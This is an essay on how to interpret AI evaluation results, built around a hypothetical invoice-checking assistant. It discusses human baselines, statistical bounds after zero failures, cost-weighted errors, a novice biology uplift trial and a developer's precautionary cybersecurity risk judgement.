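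A more obvious worry is that a language model rates the items used to test language models. They reply that the rating model only applies rubrics written by human experts, and that models have agreed well with experts on this task. That answers part of the worry, but a model could still overlook a demand that is hard for models and effortless for people, such as reading a faded digit, if the rubric doesn't mention it.

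The levels also need units. In Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, the level of an item depends on p, the share of the world's population that would get it right:

level = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, an item that one person in 100 can solve is at level 2, and one that one in 1,000 can solve is at level 3. With a base of 4, the one-in-100 item would be at level 3.3. Romero and colleagues estimate the base separately for each ability, so that the same share of people can solve an item at a given level, whether it tests reasoning or knowledge. On the adjusted scales, AI systems stood higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

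Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues asked a language model to estimate p. The model started from real results on tests such as PISA, an international school assessment, and adjusted them for age, schooling, language and how much adults forget. To check the method, they had the model predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's, and they report small errors for their best prompts. But everyone in that sample had taken the tests, so the check can't show that the model is right about people who haven't taken them, and the adjustment is needed because of those people.

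Romero and colleagues cite earlier research on simple tasks, such as addition and anagrams, in which higher scores on the same measures of difficulty predicted more errors by both people and models. This doesn't hold for every task, as the photographed invoice shows.

### Whom to compare with

A baseline should match the claim being tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same tasks, instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the AI, and recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample makes sense for measuring how close AI is to people in general. It would be too easy a standard for the invoice assistant, because most adults have never checked an invoice and the company's claim is about its clerks.

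Two other benchmarks from late 2026 made different choices.

| | *TasteVal* | *AppSci-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Judgement in choosing and reading experiments | Building AI agents |
| People | 24 researchers with relevant experience, at least two per task | Two people per task, none of whom had written it |
| Preparation | 4 to 16 hours of paid reading | Questions to a simulated client |
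| Help from AI | For coding only | Claude Code, with Opus 4.8 |
| Human score | The best attempt on each task | Each attempt separately |

*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI with well-prepared experts who did their own thinking, while *AppSci-Bench* (2026) compares an AI agent with people who were using AI themselves. An agent could beat the unaided person and lose to the assisted one, so the two comparisons measure different things. If the clerks already use software that adds up each invoice, they should have it in the test too.

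Using the best human attempt as the baseline raises the standard. If people's scores are spread evenly between 40 and 80, the average person scores 60, but the better of two people scores 67 on average. On most tasks in *AppSci-Bench*, the agent did worse than the stronger of the two people. Its score was the mean of three successful builds, so any failed builds wouldn't have lowered it. The company uses the clerks' average because whoever is on duty checks the invoices. The best clerk's score would be the right baseline only if that clerk could check every one.

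*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, recommends that developers state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, and what resources they had. A developer without a human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' model reports from that spring with the standard and found that the reports gave many of the recommended details inconsistently. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether "better than experts" means better than a large group of qualified specialists or better than a few students.

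### From a score to a conclusion

The software, the grader and the number of attempts determine what conclusions a score can support. One correct output from an AI agent disproves the claim that it cannot do the task, so El Filali and Bedar (2026) go too far when they write in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a single correct output "proves nothing". They also write that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness. Neither a success nor a failure supports much until the evaluator has described the test.

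Jo and Wilson make the more general argument that evaluation is a form of inference. A score is evidence about a capability, and the evaluator needs a theory of what that capability is in order to interpret it. Reporting the average already assumes a theory, namely that

observed score = true score + random error

and that the errors cancel out over many items. For AI systems they often don't. Wording, settings and earlier conversation can push all the answers in the same direction. If the assistant's instructions say "approve unless something is clearly wrong", it may approve too many invoices throughout the test, and adding 2,000 more invoices would only produce a more precise estimate of the same bias. Rewording the instructions on some of the invoices would reveal it.

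Jo and Wilson offer an Evaluation Card with four entries, which the company could fill in like this.

1. *What a higher score means.* The assistant makes fewer wrong decisions on this company's invoices.
2. *How the task is structured.* It involves reading, arithmetic and comparing documents, so the company reports files and photographs separately.
3. *What varies and what stays fixed.* The invoices vary. The software and the instructions stay the same, so the result may not hold for other instructions.
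4. *Whether the conclusion survives another theory.* The company also weights each error by its cost and checks whether the assistant still comes out ahead.

The fourth entry can make a large difference. In Jo and Wilson's own experiment, some models recommended films badly. When the analysis attributed this to a lack of social reasoning, those models got low social reasoning scores. When the analysis also included world knowledge as a skill, the same answers earned much higher social reasoning scores, because ignorance of films could now explain the errors.

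Some researchers would object that a benchmark is only a quick tool for improving a model, so a rough score is good enough. Jo and Wilson accept such uses but reply that people later quote the same scores as evidence of what AI can do. Another objection is that only results in real use matter. The company might well agree, since it cares about wrong payments, not theories of reading. Jo and Wilson concede that real use is the final test, but a theory helps when conditions change. If a large supplier starts sending photographs, a company that knows why its assistant fails can anticipate trouble before the first wrong payment.

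### What a mistake costs

The evidence a claim needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. Suppose a wrongly approved invoice costs the company £400 on average, a needless query costs £10, and a clerk's check costs £3. On 160 digital files, the clerks approved three faulty invoices and queried four correct ones, so their errors and wages cost £10.75 per invoice. The assistant approved no faulty invoices and queried one correct one, so its errors cost about 6p per invoice.

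The observed miss rate of zero is an uncertain estimate because the assistant saw only 15 faulty files. If its true miss rate is p, its chance of catching all n faulty files is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3 ÷ n, unless n is very small. So after zero errors in n independent trials, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

| Trials without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
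|---|---|
| 15 | 20% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With 15 faulty files, the limit is 20%, the same as the clerks' miss rate. Even in that worst case, the assistant would cost about £7.60 per file, less than the clerks, so the small test is good enough for ordinary digital invoices.

The assistant isn't good enough for the few invoices on which a wrong approval would cost £40,000. Its worst-case cost is then about £750 per invoice, practically the same as the clerks'. A £3 check by a clerk would pay for itself if it prevented one wrong payment in about 13,000 invoices. The company would need to test the assistant on 40,000 of these large invoices, without a single wrong payment, to show by testing alone that its error rate is lower than that. Having both the assistant and a clerk check them would be more sensible.

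The rule also depends on choosing the right n. If none of the 200 invoices would have redirected a payment to a fraudster's bank account, the assistant had no chance to miss this kind of fraud. For such fraud, n is zero, and the 200 invoices put no limit on how often the assistant would miss it.

### Novices in a laboratory

The same reasoning applies where mistakes could do far more harm. AI models do better than experts on some written biology tests, which has led to concern that the models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked alone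 for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model part of the process of making a virus. The researchers who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Hong and colleagues chose the first row as their main outcome before the trial began, and AI made no significant difference on that measure. The difference in the second row could also be chance (p = 0.059). After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The participants with AI also got further on average, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

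The trial is too small to settle whether AI helps novices make viruses, so readers could cite it as proof that AI doesn't help or as a warning that it might more than double their success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The estimate of 1.4 is useful, but it is weaker evidence than the main outcome because the researchers chose the method after the trial.

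The reference class is narrow too. The trial covers novices using models from mid-2025. Most had only four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to it. Skilled users or newer models might achieve more. But a real attempt would also require obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which the tasks left out. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

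Someone deciding whether to buy an AI subscription for a student laboratory could reasonably conclude from this trial that the benefit is modest. But the trial doesn't show that the effect is also small for capable users of the best current models, which someone would need to know before removing safeguards against biological weapons.

### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI applied a similar standard to GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, before the model's release, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, a level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company paused internal Astra work that did not meet stronger controls. The lack of proof that Astra didn't have the ability was enough to justify precautions, whereas an ordinary product claim would require OpenAI to show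 that it did.

Precautions can be reasonable even when the ability is unlikely. If they cost C and would prevent a harm costing L, they are worth taking when the probability of the harm exceeds C ÷ L. If L is 100 times C, that threshold is 1%.

A critic can object that no test could prove such caution wrong, because a better prompt or harness might always bring out an ability the tests missed. A company could therefore say "cannot rule out" about any model forever, whether from real concern or because it makes the product sound powerful.

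One reply is that a threshold makes the judgement testable. In the illustrative Bayes calculation for clean items, one failure lowered the probability that the model has the capability from 50% to 24%. Four independent failures would lower it to just under 1%, so a company with a 1% threshold would have to relax its precautions. This test works only if the elicitation is good and the company publishes the threshold and the planned tests before testing.

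A second reply is that "cannot rule out" describes the evidence at one time, and later evidence can replace it. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI made a definite judgement on 1 September, when it named Astra its first model at the Critical level. That ended the uncertainty in OpenAI's view, although OpenAI was judging its own model.

The objection is still partly right when the possible harm is extreme. If the risk threshold is one in a million, no realistic number of tests can show that the risk is below it, so the precautions become permanent in practice. It is then more honest to say that testing won't settle whether to keep the precautions, and to defend them by how well they work and how burdensome they are.

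The invoice company can avoid the problem because its stakes are lower. It could write down that clerks will keep checking photographs until the assistant has caught 300 faulty ones in a row, which would put its miss rate below about 1%. They would then stop checking ordinary photographs. Another widely shared picture would not change that rule unless it showed a kind of invoice that was not among the 300.
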